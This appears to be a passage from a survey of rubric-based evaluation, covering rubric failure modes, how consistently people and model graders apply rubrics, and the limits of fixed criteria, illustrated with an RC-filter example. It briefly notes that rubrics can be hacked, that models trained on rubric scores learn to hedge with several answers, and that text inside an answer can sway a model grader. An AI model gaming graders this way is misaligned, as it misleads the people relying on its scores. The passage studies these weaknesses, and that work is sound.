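*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail. The first version of this taxonomy, RIFT, by Qi and colleagues, had eight. The examples below apply these failure modes to the filter question.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the filter well" |
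| Ungrounded verification | "States the correct cutoff frequency", with no value to check against |
| Several requirements in one criterion | "States the cutoff and what happens above it" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about signals above the cutoff |
| Misalignment | "Compares types of capacitor" |
| Rigidity | "States exactly 159 Hz" |
| Redundancy | Two criteria that both reward the right cutoff |
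| Hackability | "Uses at least five technical terms" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 1 point for the cutoff and 9 for showing the formula |

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, also lists "low signal", meaning that a rubric gives nearly the same score to answers of clearly different quality.

To test whether software can detect these faults, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics. They measured 17 properties of each rubric, such as its number of criteria and how relevant they were. A simple classifier used the changes in these properties to identify which of eight faults had been introduced, and it was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the rubrics directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. But the classifier had an advantage because it could compare each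 damaged rubric with its original, while Claude saw only one version. That comparison isn't possible when checking a new rubric, which has no flawless original.

The same paper reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. To measure how essential a criterion is, it uses the content validity ratio from educational testing:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where n of N experts call the criterion essential. If four out of five do, the ratio is 0.6. The five "experts" in this study, however, were roles played by GPT-5.5. The result therefore shows that a model and the human authors often disagreed about importance, but not which of them was right.

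### Evaluating generated rubrics

Most researchers evaluate a generated rubric by comparing it with an expert's rubric for the same question. Dhole and Agichtein adapt BLEU and ROUGE for this purpose. They match each generated criterion with the most similar expert criterion and average the scores to get precision, then do the reverse for recall.

As with answers, text overlap barely penalizes a reversed meaning and gives little credit for a good paraphrase.

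The study's results show that overlap is a poor guide to usefulness. The last column is Spearman's correlation between the scores of physicians' answers under the generated and expert rubrics.

| How the model wrote the rubric | ROUGE-L | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| With random example rubrics | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.33 |
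| After training on expert rubrics | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| With rubrics from similar questions | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Reinforcement learning made the rubrics look more like the experts' but score answers less like them.

Asking a model whether two criteria mean the same thing avoids dependence on wording, but the result depends heavily on the instructions. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, found that a match score of about 0.5 fell to as low as 0.1 when the instructions counted two criteria as a match only if one logically implied the other.

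Other tests compare how rubrics score answers. *Rubricon* (2026) measures whether generated and expert rubrics rank the same answers alike, and whether the generated rubrics' scores match the human preferences in *RubricBench*. Dhole and Agichtein also tested whether a rubric scores a physician's answer above a deliberately poor one. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated this test, even the expert rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60% of the time, so the test is a weak standard for judging other rubrics.

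Two rubrics can also rank answers the same way without rewarding the same improvements. Skalnes and colleagues therefore proposed a different test in October 2026. A model edits an answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in the generated rubric, and a grader then checks the edited answer against the expert rubric.

transfer = net number of expert criteria gained / expert criteria the original answer failed

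If the original answer failed four expert criteria and the edited answer fails three, the transfer is 25%. The test also works in reverse, by editing the answer to fail every generated criterion and counting the expert criteria it no longer meets.

Skalnes and colleagues applied the test to 105 HealthBench questions answered by GPT-5.6 Terra. When answers met all the criteria written by Claude Opus 5, they gained only 11% of the expert criteria they had been missing, and rubrics from two other models produced no clear gain. When answers failed all the generated criteria, they lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. A generated rubric could therefore help detect when a system's answers have become much worse, but it is a poor guide to improving answers that are already good.

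Part of this difference comes from the editing. Making an answer fail every generated criterion cut it to 42% of its original length on average, and removing that much text would lower almost any score. But changing one criterion at a time, with much smaller edits, produced a similar pattern. Of the generated criteria that the original answer had failed, 82% to 87% were unrelated to the expert rubric, meaning that editing the answer to meet them did not make it meet any more expert criteria. Of the generated criteria it had already met, 47% to 57% were unrelated.

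A strong model's answer probably already covers the points that both physicians and other models would think of. The remaining model-written criteria mostly concern things the physicians did not ask for. Some of these criteria may still be useful, since expert rubrics also have gaps, but a physician would have to review them to find out.

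## How consistently do people and models apply a rubric?

A rubric lists the criteria, but a person or model still has to decide whether an answer meets them. Suppose an answer to the filter question reads "About 159 Hz, and the output rolls off from there." One engineer marks the criterion "States in any wording that the filter weakens signals above the cutoff" as met, but another might mark it as not met because "from there" could mean above or below the cutoff. A model grader might give either verdict, and its verdict might change between runs.

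Researchers measure whether experts agree with each other, whether a model grader agrees with the experts, and whether the model gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer again. A model could repeat its verdicts perfectly and still disagree with every expert, so a good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

### Agreement between experts

Law has some of the longest-running evidence, because law schools have always graded long written answers. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews this research up to October 2026. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from the essays and not from the graders. The average of all 17 grades had a reliability of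 0.96. Both figures describe the same professors, since averaging the grades of k equally reliable people raises the reliability from r to

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

and with k = 17 and r = 0.58 this gives 0.96. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it belongs to one grader or to a panel.

Giving graders a model solution does not make them agree. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts with the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In another German study, grades were 5.25 points apart without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. Different people graded with and without the scheme, so it may not explain the whole difference.

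In a Thai study, three bar examiners graded 15 essays. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit, so they apparently disagreed mostly about points the regulation left open.

### Agreement between model graders and experts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for 649 Chinese legal questions. To test their model grader, Qwen3.6-27B, they had three legal experts independently mark six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The grader gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.4% of the criteria, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59. Questions have 19 criteria on average, so the grader and an expert would disagree on about four per answer. They do not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to say how much better a grader could do.

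The grader and the experts agreed more closely on the ranking of the six models than on single criteria, with a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between rankings. On average, the grader and an expert ordered only 1.5 of the 15 pairs of models differently. Many of the disagreements about single criteria cancel out in a model's average score.

In *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three graders on tasks from Chinese legal practice. They sampled at least 10% of the questions in each legal domain, and three legal experts graded every response. The table shows Pearson's correlation between each grader's scores and the experts'.

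| Grader | Case analysis | Document drafting | Client consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Shi and colleagues chose Gemini, the only one of the three that did well on every task. According to Nagl, a single expert's scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the experts' average, so Gemini came close to an expert on consultation but not on drafting. The last two columns are uncertain, however, because the benchmark has only 40 drafting tasks and 60 consultations, and a tenth of those would be four and six questions, respectively.

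Comparing a model with a panel's majority verdict, but people only with each other, can make the model look better than it is, because the majority verdict contains less random error than one person's. In a benchmark of legal research that Nagl reviews, model graders agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.64. If three attorneys and a model each gave the right verdict 85% of the time, independently, two attorneys would agree on about 75% of verdicts. The majority of the three would be right 94% of the time, and the model would agree with it on 81% of verdicts, so the model would look better than the attorneys even though all four were equally accurate.

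Measured agreement also depends on which verdicts are checked. For *RubricAtlas* (2026), one of the authors, a graduate student in finance, checked 300 yes-or-no verdicts without seeing two model graders' decisions. The graders disagreed with each other on a third of this sample, far more often than usual. The author agreed with one grader on 74% of the sample and with the other on 72%, or 81% and 78% after weighting the cases by how often they normally occur. On a different set of 940 criteria, *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.76 between a model grader and experts.

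Some criteria also require more judgment than others. *Autorubric* (2026) compared model graders with each other on questions about AI research. The graders' results differed on 14% to 15% of the criteria that required a list of points or depth, and on 27.9% of those that required critical analysis.

### Long answers

Model graders do much worse on long documents. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgments of research reports, surveys, medical reviews and other texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens. They tested eight graders, each with and without a rubric or reference, and measured how often each grader matched the experts' verdict. Most verdicts were choices between two texts, so guessing would score about 50%.

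The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4% accuracy, and the average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports, but only from 41.8% to 47.9% on another, and they lowered it on medical reviews. The graders did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so current accuracy may be higher.

In one failure, a chemist wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered software and general methods, with only a few sentences about the orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A criterion specifically about handling the unknown orientation might have prevented this discrepancy, since general coverage would not satisfy it.

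### Repeating the same judgment

*Rating Roulette* (2025) had three models each judge the same answers three times. On a set of conversations, the models' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Nagl describes a study of American law exams in which a professor graded one question twice. The professor's two sets of marks were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

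Repeating the judgment and taking the majority verdict removes much of the random variation. If a grader gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but their majority will match the usual verdict 97% of the time. This doesn't help if the usual verdict is wrong. A grader that usually marks "rolls off" as failing the filter criterion will make that mistake more often when the verdict is the majority of three runs.

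Small inconsistencies matter most when an answer has to meet every criterion. If a rubric has 20 criteria and the grader gives its usual verdict on each with 99% probability, all 20 verdicts will match its usual ones only 82% of the time. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, uses this kind of all-or-nothing rule. It measures the effect by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times and counting how often all four runs agree on single criteria, pass decisions and the overall grade.

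To compare systems reliably, a grader's scores must vary less than the differences that matter. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong systems from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent systems in the ranking.

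### Yes-or-no criteria and finer scales

Graders agree more often when they have fewer verdicts to choose from. Two studies of research reports let model graders choose among "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", then merged the last two into a single "no". The table shows the model graders' agreement with human verdicts as a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each verdict, then averages the results so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

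| Study | Grader | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRBench Pro* (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| *ResearchRubrics* (2025) | GPT-5 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.53 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.57 |

Part of the gain in agreement comes simply from having fewer categories. If an expert chooses "partially satisfied" and the grader chooses "not satisfied", merging the two verdicts turns a disagreement into an agreement, although neither judgment has changed. Nagl points out that merging also discards information. An answer in which higher frequencies "are affected" would get the same "no" as one that omits them.

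*ResearchRubrics* argues that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating systems any better, and the three systems it tested ranked in the same order with and without it. If a partly right answer deserves credit, an expert can write two yes-or-no criteria, for example one for saying that a filter treats higher frequencies differently and another for saying that it weakens them.

Finer scales make exact agreement harder. The lawyers in the study by Enguehard and colleagues agreed less often on five-point grades for correctness than on individual claims. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B's grades for short science answers matched the experts' well on two-way verdicts but less well with more detailed rubrics.

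Some studies of graded scales use a weighted kappa that gives credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, two grades i and j on a scale with n levels get a credit of

1 − (i − j)² / (n − 1)²

before the correction for chance. On a five-point scale, a 3 against a 4 earns 0.94 of full credit. A high weighted kappa can therefore hide many small disagreements, and it isn't comparable with an ordinary kappa for yes-or-no verdicts.

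### Examples and wording

In the research Nagl reviews, people agree more when a rubric is specific to the task and comes with sample answers or training. The evidence for models is more mixed. On German law exams, GPT-5's weighted kappa with human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law when the model received both a grading scheme and a sample solution. The same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. The study had only 87 scripts, including 16 in the mock exam, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

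Nagl reports that agreement with people fell when *ResearchRubrics* had a model elaborate the experts' criteria. The added words may introduce requirements the experts didn't intend. For example, if a model expanded the filter criterion to "Explains clearly and in correct technical terms that the filter attenuates signals above the cutoff", a grader might fail Answer B for writing "weakened". A short list of examples, such as "attenuates", "reduces" or "rolls off", seems safer if the criterion also accepts equivalent wordings.

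Deng, Farber and colleagues found that replacing words in an answer with synonyms also affected the grades. This is a milder form of the problem that BLEU and ROUGE have with paraphrases.

### Splitting a judgment into smaller ones

Some graders split a text into single claims and check each one. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) found that the result depends on which text the grader splits.

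If the candidate answer is "About 159 Hz," a grader that splits the candidate into claims finds one, which the reference supports, and may accept the answer as complete. A grader that splits the reference finds two claims, the second of which is missing from the candidate. If a candidate instead repeats the reference and adds "It also doubles the input voltage," splitting the candidate exposes the false addition, but splitting the reference shows only that the candidate covers both reference claims.

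Zhang tested this on 200 questions from each of three datasets. Graders labeled each candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference. Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference. The rest were false answers (typically common misconceptions) for TruthfulQA, and answers with half of the content missing for ASQA and QAMPARI. The table shows how often Gemini Flash Lite, a small model, chose the right label.

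| What the grader splits | TruthfulQA (false answers) | ASQA (incomplete answers) | QAMPARI (incomplete lists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 96.3% | 55.0% | 95.3% |
| Nothing | 93.0% | 69.8% | 99.3% |
| The reference | 95.5% | 86.8% | 99.8% |
| Both | 96.8% | 75.5% | 99.3% |

Splitting the candidate answer helped the grader detect false answers on TruthfulQA but made it worse at noticing omissions on ASQA. The loss appeared in all four models tested, while the gain was clear in only two. In further tests with Claude models, explicitly asking for completeness did not remove the loss.

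The advantage of splitting the reference depends on how strictly we define completeness. Zhang also labeled 60 candidates personally, and accepted nine that the dataset's rule counted as incomplete, since they were correct but not exhaustive. With Zhang's labels the order reversed, and the graders that split the reference made the most errors, though the graders differed by only a few answers. An evaluator therefore has to decide first whether the label should measure correctness or completeness, or score the two separately, as DeCE does.

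### Order and a model's own output

Model graders' choices can also depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the order of two creative texts, Kimi K2.6 changed its choice in 10.6% of pairs and GPT-4o mini in 78.7%. On medical reviews, the figures ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%. Zhang found reversals in at most 4% of pairs, but those pairs contrasted a copy of the reference with a false or incomplete answer. Order probably matters most when the answers are close in quality. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

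The order of a rubric's criteria could also affect grading, since an early verdict could influence later ones. LexRubric's grader judges each criterion independently to simplify the task, which should also limit such effects. *Autorubric* shuffles the options the grader chooses from.

A model may also prefer its own answers or those of related models. *DRBench Pro* tested a version of this problem that arises when a model writes the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the original questions and criteria, and Claude Opus 5 got the highest score. Kimi K2.6 then rebuilt ten of the cases. Claude Opus 5 still came first on average, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 percentage points. This is consistent with a preference for related models, though there were only ten cases and the questions changed along with the rubrics.

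LexRubric's ranking of models barely changed when Kimi K2.6 replaced Qwen3.6-27B as the grader. Only one of the 153 pairs of models switched order, even though Kimi K2.6 was also grading its own answers. But the top two models, one from each grader's family, were only 0.09 points apart, so a slight bias toward a grader's own family could decide which came first. Text within an answer can also sway a model grader.

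### Calibrating graders and handling disagreement

Organizations that run important exams calibrate their raters before grading starts. Raters mark the same few answers independently, then compare verdicts and discuss differences. If a criterion's wording caused a disagreement, the criterion's author revises it. The raters should then mark some new answers, because agreement on the old ones may only show that they remember the discussion. For the filter rubric, good practice answers would include "1,000 radians per second" and "the output rolls off from there".

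Raters can become stricter or more lenient as they work. Nagl describes how examiners detect this by mixing in answers whose marks they already know. In some exams, two people grade each answer independently, and if their grades differ widely, the answer goes to a third person. The second person shouldn't see the first grade, since people tend to move toward a grade they have seen.

Choosing raters who already agree also improves consistency. Shi and colleagues recruited 39 legal experts and picked the 17 whose work best matched the researchers' requirements to lead the checking. This makes the benchmark more uniform, but agreement within a selected group is weaker evidence of how lawyers in general would judge an answer.

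A model grader needs to be calibrated against answers that experts graded blind. The developer can adjust the grader's instructions on one set of questions and test the grader on another. The developer has to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because one study in Nagl's review found that updates shifted the severity of grades by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

Some disagreements remain after calibration because experts hold different but defensible views. Suppose we add a criterion worth 2 points for mentioning that a connected load changes the filter's cutoff. A circuit designer may insist on it, while a teacher may consider it irrelevant to a basic question. Answer B gets 10 of 12 points (83%) under the designer's rubric and 10 of 10 (100%) under the teacher's. A majority vote would produce a single score, but reporting both scores, or accepting either verdict as correct, keeps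 the disagreement visible.

Forcing a single verdict can also lead to choosing a worse grader. Nagl cites a study in which graders selected for matching forced single labels performed up to 31% worse than they could have. In the Thai bar study, where the regulation gave no rule, 22 of 26 model graders gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading. None reproduced the minority reading, although it was also defensible.

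### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement measures whether graders apply the same standard, not whether the standard is correct. Suppose the expert who writes the filter rubric forgets the 2π and requires a cutoff between 950 and 1,050 Hz. Two engineers who apply the criterion as written will both pass "1000 Hz" and fail Answer B, and a model grader may do the same in all of a hundred runs. Kappa is 1, but all these verdicts are wrong because the graders share the rubric's mistake.

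Correlation can also be high when the grades share an error. Nagl notes that the correlation can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. This wouldn't change a ranking, but it could change who passes an exam.

In one Polish study in Nagl's review, a model grader was given an examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A second model might well have also given high marks. An engineer can check the filter rubric by building the circuit and measuring its output, but in law the best available check is usually to have an expert read the answer without relying on the rubric.

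## What do rubrics capture, and what do they miss?

Even a rubric without mistakes can give a bad answer full marks, because graders check only what the expert wrote down. Rubric scores are still quite informative. The filter rubric rewards the two facts an answer must state and penalizes the two errors the engineer expected. It also gives partial credit, so an answer that states only the right cutoff gets 60%.

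The rubric also records where an answer gained and lost points. In Answer C, the cutoff earned points and the description of the filter's behavior lost them, so a student could dispute that deduction without reopening the rest of the grade. According to Nagl, candidates in German law exams have a right to the essential reasons for their grade. Nagl proposes that model graders also quote the passage behind each verdict. Quoting the passage makes a verdict easier to check, although a grader can quote the right sentence and still misread it.

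*Autorubric* takes three tests of a rubric from educational measurement. Content validity asks whether the criteria cover the subject. Construct validity asks whether scores behave as theory predicts, so that a deliberately improved answer scores higher. Criterion validity asks whether scores match an outside measure, such as whether a circuit works. (The word "criterion" here means the outside measure, not a line of the rubric.)

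### Errors that no criterion names

Suppose we add a false sentence to Answer B: "Doubling the resistor doubles the cutoff frequency." Doubling the resistor actually halves the cutoff, from 159 Hz to about 80 Hz, so a reader who wanted a higher cutoff would change the resistor in the wrong direction. The answer still scores 100% because no criterion covers the claim.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks, and a second model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and drugs the patient should not take. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, read 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of their reviews, they said the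 error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench, the paired AUC, which is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties, was 0.599, so the original's win rate was only about 20 percentage points higher than the damaged version's. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the paired AUC was close to chance.

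The reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds mattered, yet the rubrics were among the worst at detecting them. An expert can predict that an answer might recommend the wrong treatment, but can't predict every drug it might mention or every wrong dose it might give.

Specific criteria help when they cover the fact in question. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used detailed rubrics that a model had written with access to the correct information. When they removed the criteria that checked facts, the AUC for the hardest errors fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

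One remedy is to add criteria for known types of error. With a criterion for each of the 13 types, graders caught 91% of the invented studies and 62% of the wrong treatments, but they also marked many real studies as invented, especially ones published after the graders' training data ended. The criteria also covered exactly the types of error being tested, which nobody could arrange in practice.

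Another remedy is to check every claim against outside sources. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. The checker first had to list an answer's claims, and its list included the inserted error 88.7% of the time. It then found no support for 87.5% of the errors it had listed, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also flagged unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been real errors, and the rate of false alarms is unknown.

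The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues describes a more radical method, implicit error counting, in which the grader lists what an answer gets wrong instead of checking what it gets right. Only a grader who knew electronics would catch the sentence about doubling the resistor, so this method loses the main advantage of a specific rubric, which is that the criteria already contain the expert's knowledge.

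These results show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer contains no serious error. The medical errors were artificial, though, so the results don't measure how often real answers contain errors that rubrics miss.

### Steps that depend on each other

A weighted sum ignores how criteria depend on each other. Suppose the filter question also asks whether a 10 kHz signal gets through, and the rubric gives 6 points for the cutoff and 4 for using it to answer that question. One candidate replies, "The cutoff is 159 kHz, so a 10 kHz signal passes almost untouched." The conclusion follows from the wrong cutoff, so a grader who judges each criterion separately may award the 4 points. The reply then scores 40%, although both of its statements are false.

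*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Some criteria have a prerequisite, as in this example, and others apply only in certain circumstances. For instance, a penalty for omitting a warning about medical uncertainty makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

The simplest solution is a hard gate, which removes the credit for a later step whenever the earlier one fails. Lv and colleagues propose a softer rule called GEAR. For a criterion with one prerequisite, it is

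adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where p is the grader's estimated probability that the answer meets the later criterion, q is the same for the earlier one, and λ is the share of credit that survives if the earlier step fails. They set λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that doesn't apply.

With λ = 0.2, the reply about the 10 kHz signal gets 0.8 of the 4 points, and its score falls from 40% to 8%. If the cutoff in another reply was unclear and the grader was only 70% sure it was right, the soft rule would give that reply 72%, compared with 82% for a plain weighted sum.

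Lv and colleagues used each rule to train two small models, then averaged the models' scores on benchmarks for health, writing and Chinese legal practice.

| Rule used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependence. One likely reason is that graders make mistakes, and with a hard gate a single wrong verdict removes all the credit that depends on it. The experiment is only indirect evidence about grading, because it measured how well each rule trains a model, not how well the rule's scores match an expert's.

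German examination law takes the opposite approach to dependent steps. Nagl explains that an examiner may not count an error again in the steps that follow from it. A student who leaves out 2π, gets a cutoff of 1000 Hz and concludes that a 500 Hz signal lies below it has reasoned correctly from a wrong number. The second step shows skill and deserves credit in an exam, but an engineer who relies on the answer gets two false statements. A rubric's author therefore has to decide whether the score should measure the writer's ability or the usefulness of the answer.

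Rubric steps that don't apply to an answer cause a related problem. In one of Nagl's examples, question A is worth 4 points and step B is worth 6, but a defensible answer to A makes B unnecessary. Scoring that answer out of 10 caps it at 40%, while scoring it out of 4 can give full marks for much less work. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets made by AI agents, has 36 criteria that apply only to some tasks. It excludes those that don't apply and redistributes their weight within the same category, so each category's share of the score stays the same.

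### Small merits and fatal mistakes

A weighted sum also lets many minor strengths make up for a fatal error. Suppose the engineer adds ten useful details to the filter rubric, worth 2 points each, bringing its total to 30 points. A version of Answer A that includes all ten would score (4 + 20 − 5) / 30, or 63%, even though its cutoff is still wrong by a factor of a thousand. The penalty for the wrong magnitude would have to be 24 points to bring that score down to zero, and the engineer would have to raise the penalty with every new detail.

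A gate on the whole score avoids this problem, because an answer with the fatal error fails whatever else it contains. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for the AI sales assistant of a Chinese matchmaking service. A critical failure in areas such as safety or price accuracy blocks the assistant's release, however good its other scores are.

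However, a gate magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly reports the fatal error in 5% of good answers, those answers all get zero. With a 5-point penalty in the 30-point rubric instead, each would lose only 17 percentage points. An expert should therefore confirm any verdict that triggers a gate.

Some rubrics instead deliberately limit how many points an error can lose. The physics rubric in *A good diagram is valuable despite the choice of a mathematical approach* (2016) divides a problem into sections and lists common mistakes for each, with a catch-all entry for any others. An answer can't lose more points in a section than the section is worth. Under this rule, Answer A would lose only the 6 points for the cutoff and get 40% on the original rubric. This is fair to a student who made one mistake, but it also means that no single mistake can make an answer fail.

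Experts also disagree about which mistakes are fatal. Nagl reports that German legal scholars therefore want fatal mistakes listed in advance on each grading sheet. With such a list, a model grader might have caught the fundamental errors it missed in the three Polish judgments, but nobody has tested this.

### Long lists, old facts and full marks

An answer can gain points by offering more than one possibility. "The cutoff is 159 Hz, or 1000 Hz by another convention, and higher frequencies are weakened" scores 100% on the filter rubric because it includes the right cutoff, and 1000 Hz is not far enough off to trigger the penalty for a wrong magnitude. The engineer could prevent this by requiring a single value. The problem is more serious when developers train a model on rubric scores, since the model can learn to include more possibilities in its answers. Farrow and colleagues cite research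 in which such training made answers more complete but less accurate.

Criteria can also go out of date. Blood pressure targets and statutes change, unlike the filter formula, and a rubric that requires an old figure will penalize answers that give the new one. Nagl recommends treating a corrected rubric as a new version and regrading every answer affected by the change. Benchmark scores from before and after a correction are therefore not directly comparable.

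Rubrics also become worse at telling answers apart as the answers improve. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one model meets each criterion 95% of the time and another 97%, all independently. Both models will get full marks on about 44% of questions, and for those the rubric can't show which answer is better. Chen, Han and colleagues describe how the best answers' scores bunch together and soon reach the maximum.

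Ties at the top are sometimes acceptable. The filter rubric gives 100% both to Answer B and to a longer answer that also derives the formula, which should be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answers are correct. The ties matter more to a developer choosing between two strong models.

*MBABench-2.0* gives less weight to nine of its 129 criteria because its finance experts expect those nine to be worse at separating strong agents from weak ones. These criteria mostly check whether an agent preserved existing material in a spreadsheet. The lower weights make the score better for ranking agents, but possibly worse for deciding whether a spreadsheet is usable, because destroying existing data is a serious mistake even if few agents make it.

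### Can a fixed list of criteria ever be complete?

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, proved that every fixed, finite set of criteria fails for some notion of quality. For any criteria c₁ to cₙ, there is a measure of true quality R that varies between answers but has no correlation with any weighted sum of the criteria. In symbols,

min E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R)

where the minimum covers every possible choice of the weights α and the constant β. The left side is the average squared error of the best prediction that the criteria allow. The right side is the error from ignoring the criteria and guessing the average quality every time.

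For example, suppose the rubric for the filter question checks only the cutoff and the behavior, and all four combinations of right and wrong are equally common. A teacher worries most about answers that mislead students. She thinks fully right answers are safe, and so are fully wrong ones, because students will notice that something is off, but she thinks half-right answers are dangerous.

| Answer | Right cutoff | Right behavior | Safe for students |
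|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the cutoff right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the behavior right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both parts wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Half of the answers with the right cutoff are safe, and so are half of those with the wrong cutoff. The same is true of the behavior. So no choice of weights can predict safety better than guessing 0.5 every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25.

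The general proof uses the same idea. The n criteria and the constant can describe at most n + 1 independent patterns of variation between answers. If answers can vary in more ways than that, R can be a pattern that is left over.

The result assumes that the criteria are fixed in advance, that the score is a weighted sum, and that R can be anything, including something chosen to defeat the criteria. If the score didn't have to be a weighted sum, the example would no longer work, because a rule based on whether the two verdicts match would identify every safe answer. But no rule based on the two criteria would help if the teacher cared only about a warning that connecting a load changes the cutoff, and this warning was equally common in all four groups.

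The theorem proves that a bad case exists, but not that such cases are common or that any expert cares about them, so it doesn't measure how much real rubrics miss. Gupta and colleagues say they intend it to give insight into how fixed criteria fail, not to dispute how well those criteria perform in real settings. Chen, Han and colleagues go further in their survey and write that a fixed rubric's chance of matching true quality approaches zero as tasks become more varied. The theorem does not show this, because it assigns no probabilities to different notions of quality.

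The theorem is most relevant to generic rubrics that apply the same few criteria, such as clarity and depth, to every question. Writing new criteria for each question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the list for any one question is still finite. Gupta and colleagues informally conjecture that a model could avoid the limit by generating criteria as needed, but model-written criteria have their own defects.

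### JudgmentBench: rubrics against pairwise comparison

If experts recognize quality that they can't fully put into criteria, asking them which of two answers they prefer may work better than using a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practicing lawyers who had a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks, which included drafting a client email about a merger and analyzing a deposition, came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Lawyers had written a rubric for each task, and other lawyers had reviewed it.

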